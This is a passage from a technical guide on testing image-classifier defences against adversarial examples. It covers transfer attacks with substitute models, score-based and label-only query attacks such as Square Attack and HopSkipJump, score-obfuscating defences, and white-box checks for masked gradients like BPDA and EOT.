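Attackers also choose what to train the substitute on. Mahmood and colleagues distinguish a "pure" black-box attack, prepared without querying the target, from an "adaptive" one, which trains the substitute on the target's outputs.

The pure attack has four steps:

1. Take the training pictures with their original labels.
2. Train a substitute on them.
3. Make adversarial images on the substitute.
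4. Send the images to the target.

The same images serve for every defence, which makes the pure attack convenient for comparing many of them.

The adaptive attack goes back to work by Papernot and others on copying a model through its answers. Mahmood and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Take the available training pictures and discard their labels.
2. Send each picture to the target and record the label it returns, O(x).
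3. Train the substitute on the pictures with these labels.
4. From each picture, make a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓs(x)), where s is the substitute's score for the label O(x). Add the new pictures to the set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Make adversarial images on the final substitute and send them to the target.

The new pictures in step 4 lie in directions where the substitute's score changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help locate its class boundaries. Mahmood and colleagues set λ to 0.1, about 26 grey levels, and used four rounds. The set doubles each round, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures trains the last substitute on 400,000. Labelling them takes 400,000 queries even if the attacker saves every earlier answer.

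Mahmood and colleagues measured the benefit by running both attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with the same substitute architecture, the same momentum attack and ε = 0.1. The adaptive version raised the success rate by 20% or more on seven of nine defences. The seven included k-winners-take-all and an error-correcting output code, the only two defences they classed as architecture changes.

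It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the labels. A network that fits its training pictures well gives most of them their original label, so relabelling those pictures changes little. The adaptive substitute was also trained on eight times as many pictures. A control could train the pure attack's substitute on the same number of extra pictures, labelled by an undefended network.

Query access also did not make up for a lack of data. The undefended network classified 79.3% of images correctly when the adaptive momentum attack used 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and 38.4% when the pure attack used all of it.

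More importantly for modified architectures, the attack adapted to the target only through the labels. The substitute was always a small ordinary network with four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and standard ReLU activations, even when the target was a ResNet with k-winners-take-all. An attacker who knows the modification could build it into the substitute and train that substitute on the target's outputs. This is the version to run when the attacker also has the data and enough queries.

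### How much the match matters: RobustBlack

The best measurements of how much an attack gains when the substitute more closely matches the target concern adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues tested 13 black-box attacks (14 in some experiments) against nine defended networks, which they count as eight defences. They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures and an L∞ budget of 4/255, and measured success as the share of pictures whose predicted label changed under attack.

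They began with two ResNet-50s, one undefended and one adversarially trained, and made the adversarial images on undefended substitutes. BASES and TREMBA in the table below also use the target's outputs. BASES uses them to adjust how much weight it gives each of its ten substitutes, and TREMBA uses them to search among perturbations that a generator has learned to produce.

| Success rate, % | Undefended target | Adversarially trained target |
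|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, one substitute | 57.77 | 1.53 |
| LGV, many versions of one substitute | 90.11 | 1.33 |
| BASES, ten substitutes | 81.08 | 2.83 |
| TREMBA, four substitutes | 89.56 | 3.56 |

Another of their tables lists 2.92% for LGV against the adversarially trained network. The more elaborate attacks outperformed MI-FGSM by more than 20 points on the undefended target, but by about two points at most on the defended one.

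The defended network is more robust than the undefended one, but these figures, which come from attacks transferred from undefended substitutes, greatly overstate its robustness. AutoAttack, which had access to the network's weights, succeeded on 43.84% of pictures at the same budget. Adversarial images therefore existed for at least that many pictures, but the best attack in the table found them for less than a tenth as many.

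Djilani and colleagues then changed the substitutes, comparing an ordinary WideResNet-101-2, a wider and deeper relative of ResNet-50, with an adversarially trained one. For attacks that use an ensemble, they added an adversarially trained Swin-B, a vision transformer (a network that divides the picture into patches and compares them with each other).

| Target | Attack | Success with ordinary substitutes, % | Success with robust substitutes, % |
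|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | GHOST | 49.36 | 17.95 |
| Undefended ResNet-50 | BASES | 81.08 | 17.94 |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | GHOST | 0.53 | 8.16 |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | BASES | 1.26 | 12.55 |

On average, ordinary substitutes did 35 points better than robust ones against the undefended target, and robust substitutes did about 6.4 points better than ordinary ones against the robust targets. So substitutes work best when their robustness is similar to the target's. Djilani and colleagues say that BlackboxBench, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, shows the same trend.

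They are not impressed by the improvement, since even the best result against Swin-L was only 12.55%. That is fair from an attacker's point of view, but a tenfold rise in success without any change to the target is alarming for someone measuring robustness. The best result also falls short of AutoAttack, which succeeded on 25.98% of pictures against the same network. The BASES result may partly reflect how closely its substitute models matched the target, and not only the target's robustness, because its ensemble included Swin-B, a smaller network of the same design from the same team.

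To look for the cause, Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets lined up better with those of robust substitutes than with those of ordinary substitutes, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. This agrees with the linear example, although cosine similarity between gradients only roughly predicts whether a sign-based attack will succeed.

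LGV was one of two attacks that gained little from a robust substitute. LGV trains the substitute further at a high learning rate, which removed its robustness. Ten saved versions of the robust substitute all had 0% robust accuracy, while ten ghost networks made from the same substitute averaged 51.54%. The substitute had matched the target well before the extra training but no longer did afterwards. Testers who fine-tune or prune a matched substitute should check that it still behaves like the target.

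A similar effect may have weakened one defence, the network ranked second under AutoAttack, which combines a robust model with an ordinary one. MI-FGSM attacks made on ordinary substitutes succeeded against it on 2.03% of pictures, compared with 0.56% for Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary model shares weaknesses with the substitutes, which is plausible, though the rates are small. The same problem would probably affect other built-in ensembles that include an undefended network.

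It is uncertain how far these results carry over to masks, new activations or random weights. Adversarial training changes what a network learns in a fairly consistent way, so two robust networks from different teams resemble each other. Two networks with different random masks might be more similar than that, or less similar. The 6.4-point figure is therefore not an estimate for any of these defenses. The same comparison could easily be run with one of these modifications in place of adversarial training.

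### Attacks built to cross architectures

Newer attacks are designed to depend less on a well-matched substitute. Much of this work concerns transfer between convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small local patterns, and vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer. Attack images made on one kind often work poorly against the other.

In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose joint attention distillation (JAD). They attack a convolutional network, VGG-16, and a vision transformer, ViT-base, with PGD and MI-FGSM. For each image, they compute an attention map from each network, marking the regions that most affect that network's prediction. They merge the two maps, giving more weight to the network with the stronger average response. Then they train a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in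 steps, to concentrate its changes in the regions the merged map marks as important.

Li and colleagues report that their attack succeeded more often, and with fewer queries, than four earlier attacks when tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet. The target models included convolutional networks and transformers.

This comparison has two limitations. JAD learned from both VGG-16 and ViT-base, while the rival methods that needed a substitute got only VGG-16, so some of JAD's advantage on transformers could come from having learned from one. It would be fairer to give the rivals an ensemble of the same two networks. The perturbation budget was also 16/255, four times the budget in RobustBlack.

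JAD's successes can't be credited to transfer alone either, because the attack produces several candidates for each picture, queries the target about them and keeps the best.

Testers who use JAD or a similar generator should also measure ‖x′ − x‖ on the final image and reject anything over the budget ε. JAD works on a compressed code of the image and, as described, applies the L∞ limit to changes in that code. A decoder then turns the code back into an image. A small change in the code can produce a larger change in some pixels, and compression alters the image slightly even without an attack.

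For a modified architecture, such an attack is a useful addition when the attacker doesn't know the defence, because it should depend less on the particular features of one ordinary network. It does not replace matched substitutes, because both of JAD's teachers are undefended and a modified network may not be weak in the regions that matter to both of them. If the attacker knows the modification, the natural extension is to add a matched substitute as a third teacher, or to use all three networks in an ordinary ensemble attack and see whether the generator adds anything.

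### Signs of a weak transfer test

The most common sign of a weak test is that every source network is undefended. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet have different designs, but attacks transferred from them can't support a claim of robustness against attackers who have read the paper.

Too few steps are another sign of a weak attack. In the worst cases, the attack can't use its full budget. Five steps of 1/255, for example, can change a pixel value by at most 5/255, even if the budget is 8/255. Once an attack has enough steps to use the full budget, adding more may help little. With undefended substitutes and a budget of 16/255, Djilani and colleagues increased MI-FGSM from 10 steps to 50, and its success rate against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 rose only from 10.52% to 12.67%. The rate stayed low because the substitutes were unsuitable. A success rate that levels off is therefore good evidence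 that the attack had enough steps, but it doesn't show that the substitutes were suitable.

If a test uses only one source network, the defense may look robust because that network happened to produce weak attacks. This applies to matched substitutes too, since one random mask or one set of initial weights may give unusually poor attack directions. The designer should report the result for each source separately and for the ensemble, along with the share of images that fooled the substitutes. Without that share, a reader can't rule out that the attack failed even on the substitutes.

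## Testing with queries to the defended model

When a transfer attack fails, the substitute may have been too different from the target. A query attack removes this uncertainty because the attacker sends images to the defended network itself and uses its outputs to build the perturbation. If the designer holds half the neurons at zero, the outputs reflect this even if the attacker doesn't know about it. *ZOO* (2017), which introduced an early query attack, reports that the attack clearly outperformed substitute-based attacks and roughly matched the white-box C&W attack, though it took more iterations.

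A query attack can fail for reasons other than robustness. The attacker may run out of queries, or the network's outputs may be of little use for finding adversarial images even though they exist.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

A score-based attack needs a number that falls as the picture gets closer to being misclassified. The usual choice is the margin f(x), measured against the highest-scoring wrong class. Without the weights, the attacker can't compute the gradient of f, but can measure it by moving one colour value slightly up and then slightly down:

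∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

Here h is a small step, and eᵢ is 1 at colour value i and 0 everywhere else. Each value takes two queries. Estimating the full gradient once therefore takes 6,144 queries for a 32 × 32 × 3 picture and 301,056 for a 224 × 224 × 3 picture, the usual size for ImageNet. Twenty steps of PGD would need about six million queries for one ImageNet picture.

Many later attacks test random directions instead, changing every value at once. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the common form:

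g = (1/m) · Σ [(f(x + μuⱼ) − f(x)) / μ] · uⱼ, summed over m random directions uⱼ,

where μ is the step size. This costs m + 1 queries, however large the picture is.

The linear target from the transfer example has weights (3, −2, 1, 1). The direction (1, −1, 1, 1) has a slope of 7, so it contributes (7, −7, 7, 7). The direction (1, 1, −1, 1) has a slope of 1, so it contributes (1, 1, −1, 1). The average of these contributions, (4, −3, 3, 4), matches the signs of all four weights after three queries, while the value-by-value method would need eight.

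The gradient is much harder to estimate for real pictures. For a linear margin with d inputs, an estimate from m directions has a cosine similarity of roughly √(m / (m + d + 1)) with the true gradient, which is 0.18 for 100 directions on a CIFAR-10 picture. The attacker can still make progress with this estimate, but it takes many steps.

These attacks estimate the network's own gradient, so a modification that makes the gradient useless to PGD will often defeat them too.

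### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, avoid gradients altogether. The L∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose a sign at random and set the whole square to ε above or ε below the original picture.
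3. Query the network. Keep the change if the margin fell, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using smaller squares as the attack goes on, until the label flips or the queries run out.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, and the attack halves this share eight times over 10,000 queries. The side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3 on ImageNet and from 7 pixels to 1 on CIFAR-10. Throughout, nearly every colour value differs from the original by the maximum allowed, because successful L∞ perturbations usually reach that limit.

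With a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the attack fooled an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 on essentially every picture. It needed 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. On VGG-16 the median was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the pictures. When Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own sign, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401.

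Square Attack only compares margins, so it can succeed where gradients are misleading. On one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, with an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left a robust accuracy of 36.0%, and Square Attack left 2.4%. But two other score-based query attacks, SimBA and SignHunter, left 75.8% and 94.9% on the same network. A paper that reports that a query attack failed should name the attack, and preferably include results from several.

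Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares partly because convolutional networks are sensitive to them. A change to the early layers could conceivably reduce that sensitivity without making the network robust to other perturbations. The attack also works outside convolutional networks, since Javeri and colleagues report 97.90% success on an undefended vision transformer within 1,000 queries. It's still worth adding an attack that doesn't use squares, such as one based on random directions.

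### Attacks that use only the label

An attacker who sees only the label can't tell whether a small change to the original picture has helped, because the label usually stays the same. Label-only (decision-based) attacks therefore tend to start from a picture that the network already misclassifies and move it towards the original.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced Boundary Attack, which the designers of defective convolutional networks also used. It has four steps:

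1. Start from a picture that the network misclassifies.
2. Propose a small random change that also brings the picture closer to the original.
3. Query the network. Keep the change if the label is still wrong, and otherwise discard it.
4. Adjust the step size and repeat.

Boundary Attack learns little from the proposals it discards. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, makes use of both outcomes:

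1. Mix the original with more and more random noise until the label changes.
2. Search between this picture and the original by repeated halving, and stop just on the wrong side of the boundary where the label changes.
3. From there, try many tiny random changes uⱼ, starting with 100 and using more in later rounds. Give each one φⱼ = +1 if the label is still wrong and −1 if it is correct again.
4. Average the products φⱼuⱼ. The result points approximately away from the correct class.
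5. Take a step in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong. Then return to step 2.

This gives a usable gradient direction from yes-or-no answers, but only near the boundary, where small changes flip the label. The L∞ version steps along the sign of the average.

A more recent attack, *ADBA* (2024), saves queries by comparing two directions at the same distance from the original image instead of locating the boundary precisely. If only one of them fools the network, that direction is the better one.

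HopSkipJump returns the misclassified image it found that is closest to the original, and the tester counts it as a success only if that distance is at most ε. HopSkipJump may not be the best choice for every test. According to Suya and colleagues, gradient estimates work better for finding the smallest perturbation, while random search tends to do better at a fixed L∞ budget, whether the attack sees scores or only labels.

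### Setting the query limit

Chen and colleagues ran each attack against an undefended ResNet on CIFAR-10. They report the median L2 distance between the adversarial and original images after different numbers of queries.

| Queries per picture | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

On an undefended network at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack both fail on more than half the pictures with 1,000 queries. With 5,000, HopSkipJump succeeds on most of them and Boundary Attack still fails on most. With 20,000, both succeed on most. A designer who stopped Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries could have reported that this undefended network resists it. A result at one small query limit is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the tester should always run the same attack on the undefended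 model.

The right query limit depends on the claim. For a claim about a deployed service, the limit should reflect how many queries an attacker could send in practice. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, the cost of queries and the wish to avoid suspicion as practical constraints. These constraints can be loose. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute, enough for 10,000 queries in under six minutes. An attacker who has an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware may face no limit.

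A claim that the network has few adversarial images should not depend on a query limit, so the tester should continue for as long as computing time allows. The customary 10,000 queries is a reasonable start for a score-based attack. Label-only attacks need more. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump with up to 25,000 queries, and it had still not converged on ImageNet.

Plotting the success rate against the number of queries is much better than reporting one point. If the curve is still rising at the query limit, more queries would fool the model on more pictures. If it is flat, more of the same queries probably won't help, though this could be because few adversarial images exist or because the model's answers don't guide the attack. Plotting the undefended model on the same axes shows how quickly the attack normally works.

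For most attacks, one long run gives the whole curve if the tester records the query at which each image first fools the network. Square Attack is an exception because it bases its schedule of square sizes on the query limit. An attack planned for 10,000 queries and stopped at 1,000 will still be using fairly large squares, so a fair test at 1,000 needs a separate run.

The average number of queries can't replace the plot, since it usually covers only successful attacks. In the tests by Javeri and colleagues, Square Attack succeeded on 99.38% of CIFAR-10 pictures without a defence, using 112 queries on average. With their defence, it succeeded on 30.71%, using 11. The average probably fell because the stripes and the first few squares fooled the most vulnerable pictures, and the search then fooled almost none of the rest. Without the success rates, the lower average would suggest that the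 defence made the attack ten times easier.

### Random, flat and missing answers

A modification can stop a query attack by making the model's answers less informative, without removing any adversarial images. How to fix the test depends on how the answers have changed.

With random weights, the noise in the scores can easily be larger than the effect of one small change to the picture. Suppose the noise in each margin has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a change lowers the true margin by 0.02. The difference between two single answers then has a standard deviation of 0.14, so its sign is nearly random. If the attacker queries each picture 200 times and averages the answers, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.01 and the improvement is usually visible. The adversarial image exists despite the noise, but finding it takes 200 times as many queries. Larger changes to the picture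 also help, because they move the margin further relative to the noise. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can repeat each query and take the most common answer.

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise only when the network's confidence, its highest class probability, is low. Clean images rarely have such low confidence, but an attacker's queries near the decision boundary usually do. On ImageNet, adding noise below a confidence of 0.3 reduced the success rates of four score-based targeted attacks from 96.5–100% to 8% or less, and label-only attacks failed completely. Clean accuracy dropped by about one percentage point.

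The original evaluation used the published attacks with default settings and did not adapt them to average repeated answers. Javeri and colleagues later tested a version of this defence with untargeted Square Attack, which succeeded on 64.09% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 83.52% of ImageNet pictures on a ResNet-50, even without averaging. Some of the difference from the original result arises because any wrong label counts as a success in an untargeted attack, and because the noise settings differed. Still, the original result clearly depended on the choice of attack.

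Scores can also be too coarse for an attack to use. If a network returns probabilities rounded to two decimals, a change that lowers the top one from 0.984 to 0.976 leaves the reported value at 0.98. Square Attack would discard this change because it keeps only those that improve the reported score. A very confident network can cause the same problem without deliberate rounding, since its top probability may print as 1.00 for a wide range of pictures.

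When rounded scores stall a score-based attack, the simplest fix is to let it accept changes that leave the score the same, so that the search can keep moving across the flat region. A label-only attack is more reliable, because the label changes at the boundary however coarse the scores are. The tester can also run the score-based attack on the unrounded logits. If it succeeds there but fails on the rounded scores, the rounding was keeping the attack from finding adversarial images.

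Testing needs more care when the network can refuse to answer, as a network with an output code could when its output lies far from every class's string. HopSkipJump usually starts from noise, and may fail at once because the network refuses the noisy picture. The attacker can instead start from a clean photograph of another class, which the network accepts, and treat every refusal on the way to the original as an unsuccessful query. The designer should say whether a refused adversarial image counts as a success for the defence, and how many clean pictures the network refuses.

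Some services block users who send many similar pictures. This protects the service but is separate from the architecture, so testers should switch it off when they test the architecture. In all these cases the attacker needs extra queries, so a tester who applies a remedy without raising the query limit may see the attack succeed less often and wrongly conclude that the defence is strong.

### Dashed Line Defense

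Two defences from 2026 target score-based attacks by altering only the scores the network returns. Neither changes the architecture, but they show that a defence can make a model more resistant to score-based queries without making the network itself more robust.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, misreport the margin. They divide the possible margins into intervals of length τ. If the true margin lies a distance r into an interval that starts at b, the defence returns one of two values:

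- upper line: b + hτ + (1 − h)r
- lower line: b + hτ − hr

Thin alternating strips within each interval decide which line applies. The predicted label never changes.

Their settings are τ = 6 and h = 0.3. Suppose the attacker's current image has a true margin of 4.5, which falls in a lower strip. The defence reports 1.8 − 0.3 × 4.5 = 0.45. The attacker then finds a better image, with a true margin of 4.38, but this falls in an upper strip. The defence reports 1.8 + 0.7 × 4.38 = 4.87, so the attacker rejects the image. The defence reports more than 0.45 for every smaller true margin in this interval, so an attacker who accepts only lower values cannot make progress unless a single change flips the label.

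Fu and colleagues tested this with Square Attack on ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They tried four rules for accepting a change and compared their defence with AAA-linear, an earlier method that reverses the slope of the reported margin within each interval. The figures below show a WideResNet-50's accuracy after the attack on images it had originally classified correctly.

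| Rule for accepting a change | No defence | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the margin falls | 1.6 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Reverse direction after 23 steps without progress | 5.9 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| Also accept half of the worse changes | 36.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Also accept worse changes, at a varying rate (simulated annealing) | 58.1 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

The second row is a good example of an adaptive attack, since it cuts AAA-linear's accuracy from 73.4% to 22.2%. The attack in the last row is weak at 2,500 queries, leaving 58.1% accuracy even with no defence. The 60.9% that Fu and colleagues present as the worst case for their defence therefore can't show much about it.

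They also place label-only attacks outside the scope of the defence, and say it neither helps nor harms against them. This is a serious gap. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, HopSkipJump with 5,000 queries reached a median L∞ distance of 0.017, about a third of the budget used here. Adding Dashed Line Defense would not change any labels, so the attack would work just as well.

An even simpler attack seems possible, though Fu and colleagues did not test it. In each interval, the upper line never goes below b + hτ and the lower line never goes above it, so the reported value shows which line was used. An attacker who knows τ and h can then calculate the true margin. For example, a reported value of 0.45 is below 1.8, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.45) / 0.3 = 4.5. With the true margins, ordinary Square Attack should do about as well as it does against the undefended network. An attacker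 who doesn't know τ and h would first have to estimate them from the network's outputs.

Fu and colleagues do discuss a different attack on a version that picks the line at random. The attacker repeats a query until two different values appear, then uses the larger one, which always rises with the true margin. They say this takes five queries on average when both lines are equally likely. It should take three, one for the first value and an average of two more until the other appears. They recommend the deterministic version because of this attack, but the calculation above suggests that it's no safer against someone who knows the settings.

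### Gradient Confusion Defense

For each query, Javeri and colleagues' wrapper computes how every class score changes with every colour value. It then adjusts the returned probabilities so that the gradient an attacker would infer from them points away from the network's true gradient. The probabilities may change by at most 0.5 in total, and the top class stays the same. This adds about 15% to the computing time.

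The tests used four score-based attacks with a limit of 1,000 queries. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.05.

| Success rate, % | No defence | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.38 | 30.71 |
| Bandit attack (estimates gradients) | 98.03 | 28.12 |
| Sign attack (searches for gradient signs) | 98.97 | 14.53 |

The adaptive tests used a vision transformer on ImageNet. One attack averaged ten outputs for each query and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other, Pendulum, which reverses the search direction when progress stalls, succeeded on 30.12%. Javeri and colleagues treat 30.12% as the worst case, but the standard L∞ Square Attack had already reached 33.83% on the same defended model. They do not state the norm for the adaptive tests. If it was L∞, both adaptive attacks were weaker than the standard one.

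Averaging was a poor choice in any case because the defence is deterministic. Ten identical queries return the same answer, so nine of them give the attacker no new information.

Javeri and colleagues did not test label-only attacks or allow more than 1,000 queries. They focus on score-based attacks because these are generally stronger. That is true of ordinary networks, but a defence that corrupts the scores and leaves the labels alone can easily reverse the order. On an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump reached a median L∞ distance of 0.023 within 1,000 queries, less than half the perturbation allowed in these tests. The ResNets were different, but a label-only attack would probably have fooled more than half the pictures at the same query limit, compared with 30.71% for Square Attack.

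If a designer combines a changed architecture with a wrapper like either of these, the tester should remove the wrapper and repeat the query attacks. Otherwise the tester can't tell how much of the resistance comes from the architecture.

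## Running the white-box comparison and finding masked gradients

A transfer attack can fail because the substitute is unlike the target, and a query attack can fail because the target's outputs are noisy or coarse. An attacker who has the target's weights has neither problem, so a claim of gray-box or black-box robustness needs an accompanying white-box result on the same test images, with the same norm and ε.

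Suppose an undefended network has 0% robust accuracy, and a modified one has 70% against images from matched substitutes. If the modified network scores 65% in the white-box test, nearly all of its protection remains when the attacker has full access to it. If it scores only 5%, then 65 of the 70 points depend on the attacker not knowing the weights.

Both figures are upper bounds, so a weak transfer attack makes the gap between them too wide, while a weak white-box attack makes it too narrow and can even reverse it. Undefended substitutes probably made the gap too wide in the RobustBlack tests.

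This happened with thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a string of bits before the first layer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers built a gradient attack for the encoding, and their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 80% robust accuracy against it at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. But adversarial images made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used the same images, so 80% was too high. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a stronger white-box attack that reduced the accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50%, so the encoding lowered robust accuracy by about 20 points, although the original evaluation had suggested a gain of 30.

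### How a network loses its gradients

Athalye and colleagues use an existing definition, under which a defence masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for making adversarial examples. Some networks learn this behaviour in training. For designs that make it unavoidable, they use the term "obfuscated gradients", and they distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some step in the network jumps from one value to another, as rounding does, or because of numerical errors.
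- Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the network or its input is random. A gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. The gradient is a product of the derivatives of all the steps, so fifty steps that each halve it leave about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

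The table matches these problems to common architecture changes.

| Architecture change | Likely problem | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function with jumps, such as k-winners-take-all | Shattered gradients | Use a smooth stand-in when computing gradients |
| Output code with a nearest-string rule | Shattered gradients, or vanishing ones if the outputs saturate | Attack the raw outputs, before the rule applies |
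| Built-in ensemble that votes | Shattered gradients | Average the members' scores instead of counting votes |
| Approximate or analog arithmetic | Wrong gradients, and random ones if the errors vary | Run the real circuit forwards and exact arithmetic backwards |
| Random weights, or a new mask at every run | Stochastic gradients | Average over many draws |
| A layer that feeds back into itself many times | Vanishing or exploding gradients | Replace the whole loop with a simple stand-in when computing gradients |
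| Fixed mask | None from the mask itself | Run an ordinary gradient attack |

A fixed mask multiplies each neuron's value by 0 or 1, an operation with a well-defined derivative. A neuron multiplied by 0 passes on no gradient, but the attacker loses nothing because that neuron also passes on no signal. The trained network may still have poor gradients for other reasons, and the tester should check for them.

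Another remedy works for loops that leave certain pictures unchanged. The attacker can write x = h(z), where h is a smooth function that produces only such pictures, and search over z. The gradient computation then no longer includes the loop.

### Rounding and backward-pass approximation

A classifier with one input is enough to show how an attack can fail next to an adversarial example. Its score is

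s(x) = round(10x)/10 − 0.5,

and it predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. At x = 0.56 the score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The attacker may change x by up to ε = 0.12.

The score is constant between jumps, so its derivative at 0.56 is zero. PGD moves x by α times the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so x is still 0.56 after a thousand steps. A careless tester would record the input as robust, but x = 0.44 is within the budget and its score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

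Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, gets around this. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which multiplies the derivatives from the output back to the input. BPDA keeps the forward pass unchanged and replaces the troublesome step only in the backward pass. Here the attacker treats round(10x)/10 as x, which has a derivative of 1, so each step lowers x. With α = 0.03, x moves to 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47, and the score is exactly 0 at all three. It then moves to 0.44, where the score is −0.1 and the label flips.

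An attack that removes the rounding from both passes targets the smooth network and can stop before it changes the real network's label. At x = 0.47 the smooth network's score is −0.03, so an attack that stops when the label flips would stop there, but the real score is still 0. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement in both passes, the attack either failed completely or was many times less effective.

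The stand-in for a layer f can be any smooth function g with g(x) ≈ f(x), not only the identity. Thermometer encoding sets bit k of l to 1 when x exceeds k/l, and Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp, min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1). For a network with the encoding but no adversarial training, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was 50% under the designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA.

The approximate gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD. It also needs a good choice of g, because a poor one can make a weak defence look strong.

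### Averaging over randomness

An attacker who has full knowledge of a random network knows how it draws its noise but not what the next draw will be. The sensible target is the average loss over all draws. Its gradient is the average of the gradients for the separate draws, which the attacker can estimate from m samples:

∇ₓ E[L(f_δ(x), y)] ≈ (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓL(f_δᵢ(x), y), summed over m random draws δᵢ.

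This is expectation over transformation (EOT). Each attack step now takes m gradient computations, with fresh draws every time.

Stochastic activation pruning, a 2018 defence, switches off neurons at random, with probabilities that depend on their values. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step on one random draw. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws per step, which reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. They also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. Because the defence masked gradients in two ways, a tester who fixed only one might have seen the attack fail and concluded that the defence worked.

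A random network may misclassify a picture on one run and classify it correctly on the next, so the tester has to define a successful attack. Athalye and colleagues also ran a test that counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs. Even by this rule, accuracy was below 10%.

Drawing new random samples at each step of the attack matters, as does the number of samples. Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers attacked it with a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". The perturbations had overfitted to the fixed patterns. When the attack used new patterns at every step, accuracy fell to 0.0%, even under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

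Averaging 20 draws makes an attack 20 times slower, but Athalye and colleagues argue that taking longer to attack does not make a defence more robust. The tester should increase the number of draws, m, until robust accuracy stops falling, and report the value of m.

### Checks for masked gradients

A tester often can't tell from the design whether the gradients are useful. Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of masked gradients, each of which contradicts something that must be true of a well-run attack.

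More steps should not weaken an attack. A 100-step attack could stop after one step and return that picture, so PGD should do at least as well as FGSM. If FGSM does better, PGD probably got stuck. But a network with no gradient can pass this check. In the rounding example, one step and a thousand steps give the same result, and the flat curve looks like that of an attack that has converged.

An unlimited budget should bring accuracy to zero, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. Even ε = 128/255 is enough to turn every picture the same plain grey. The network then gives every picture the same label, which is right for only 10% of CIFAR-10. If accuracy under PGD is much higher than 10% at that budget, the attack is failing. Accuracy should also fall steadily as the budget grows.

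PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, which can make the check unreliable because at a very large budget the starting noise alone ruins the picture. With ε = 0.5, a random start in the rounding example lands on a misclassified value about 40% of the time, so a few restarts would break the classifier even if its gradient were useless. The tester should also run the check from the original picture, or compare the attack with random noise of the same size.

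White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, because a white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack. Thermometer encoding failed this check. The check is useful only if the black-box attack is strong. In the rounding example, an attack that estimates gradients from small changes in the score gets a gradient of zero, just as PGD does, so both attacks fail and comparing them doesn't show whether gradients are masked. Transfer from undefended substitutes may also fail, for different reasons. Square Attack, a label-only attack and transfer from matched substitutes are better choices for the comparison.

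Random search should not find adversarial images where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. If even one succeeds on an image that PGD could not break, that is strong evidence of masked gradients. Finding none tells you very little, because random changes to thousands of colour values mostly cancel out, even on an undefended network.

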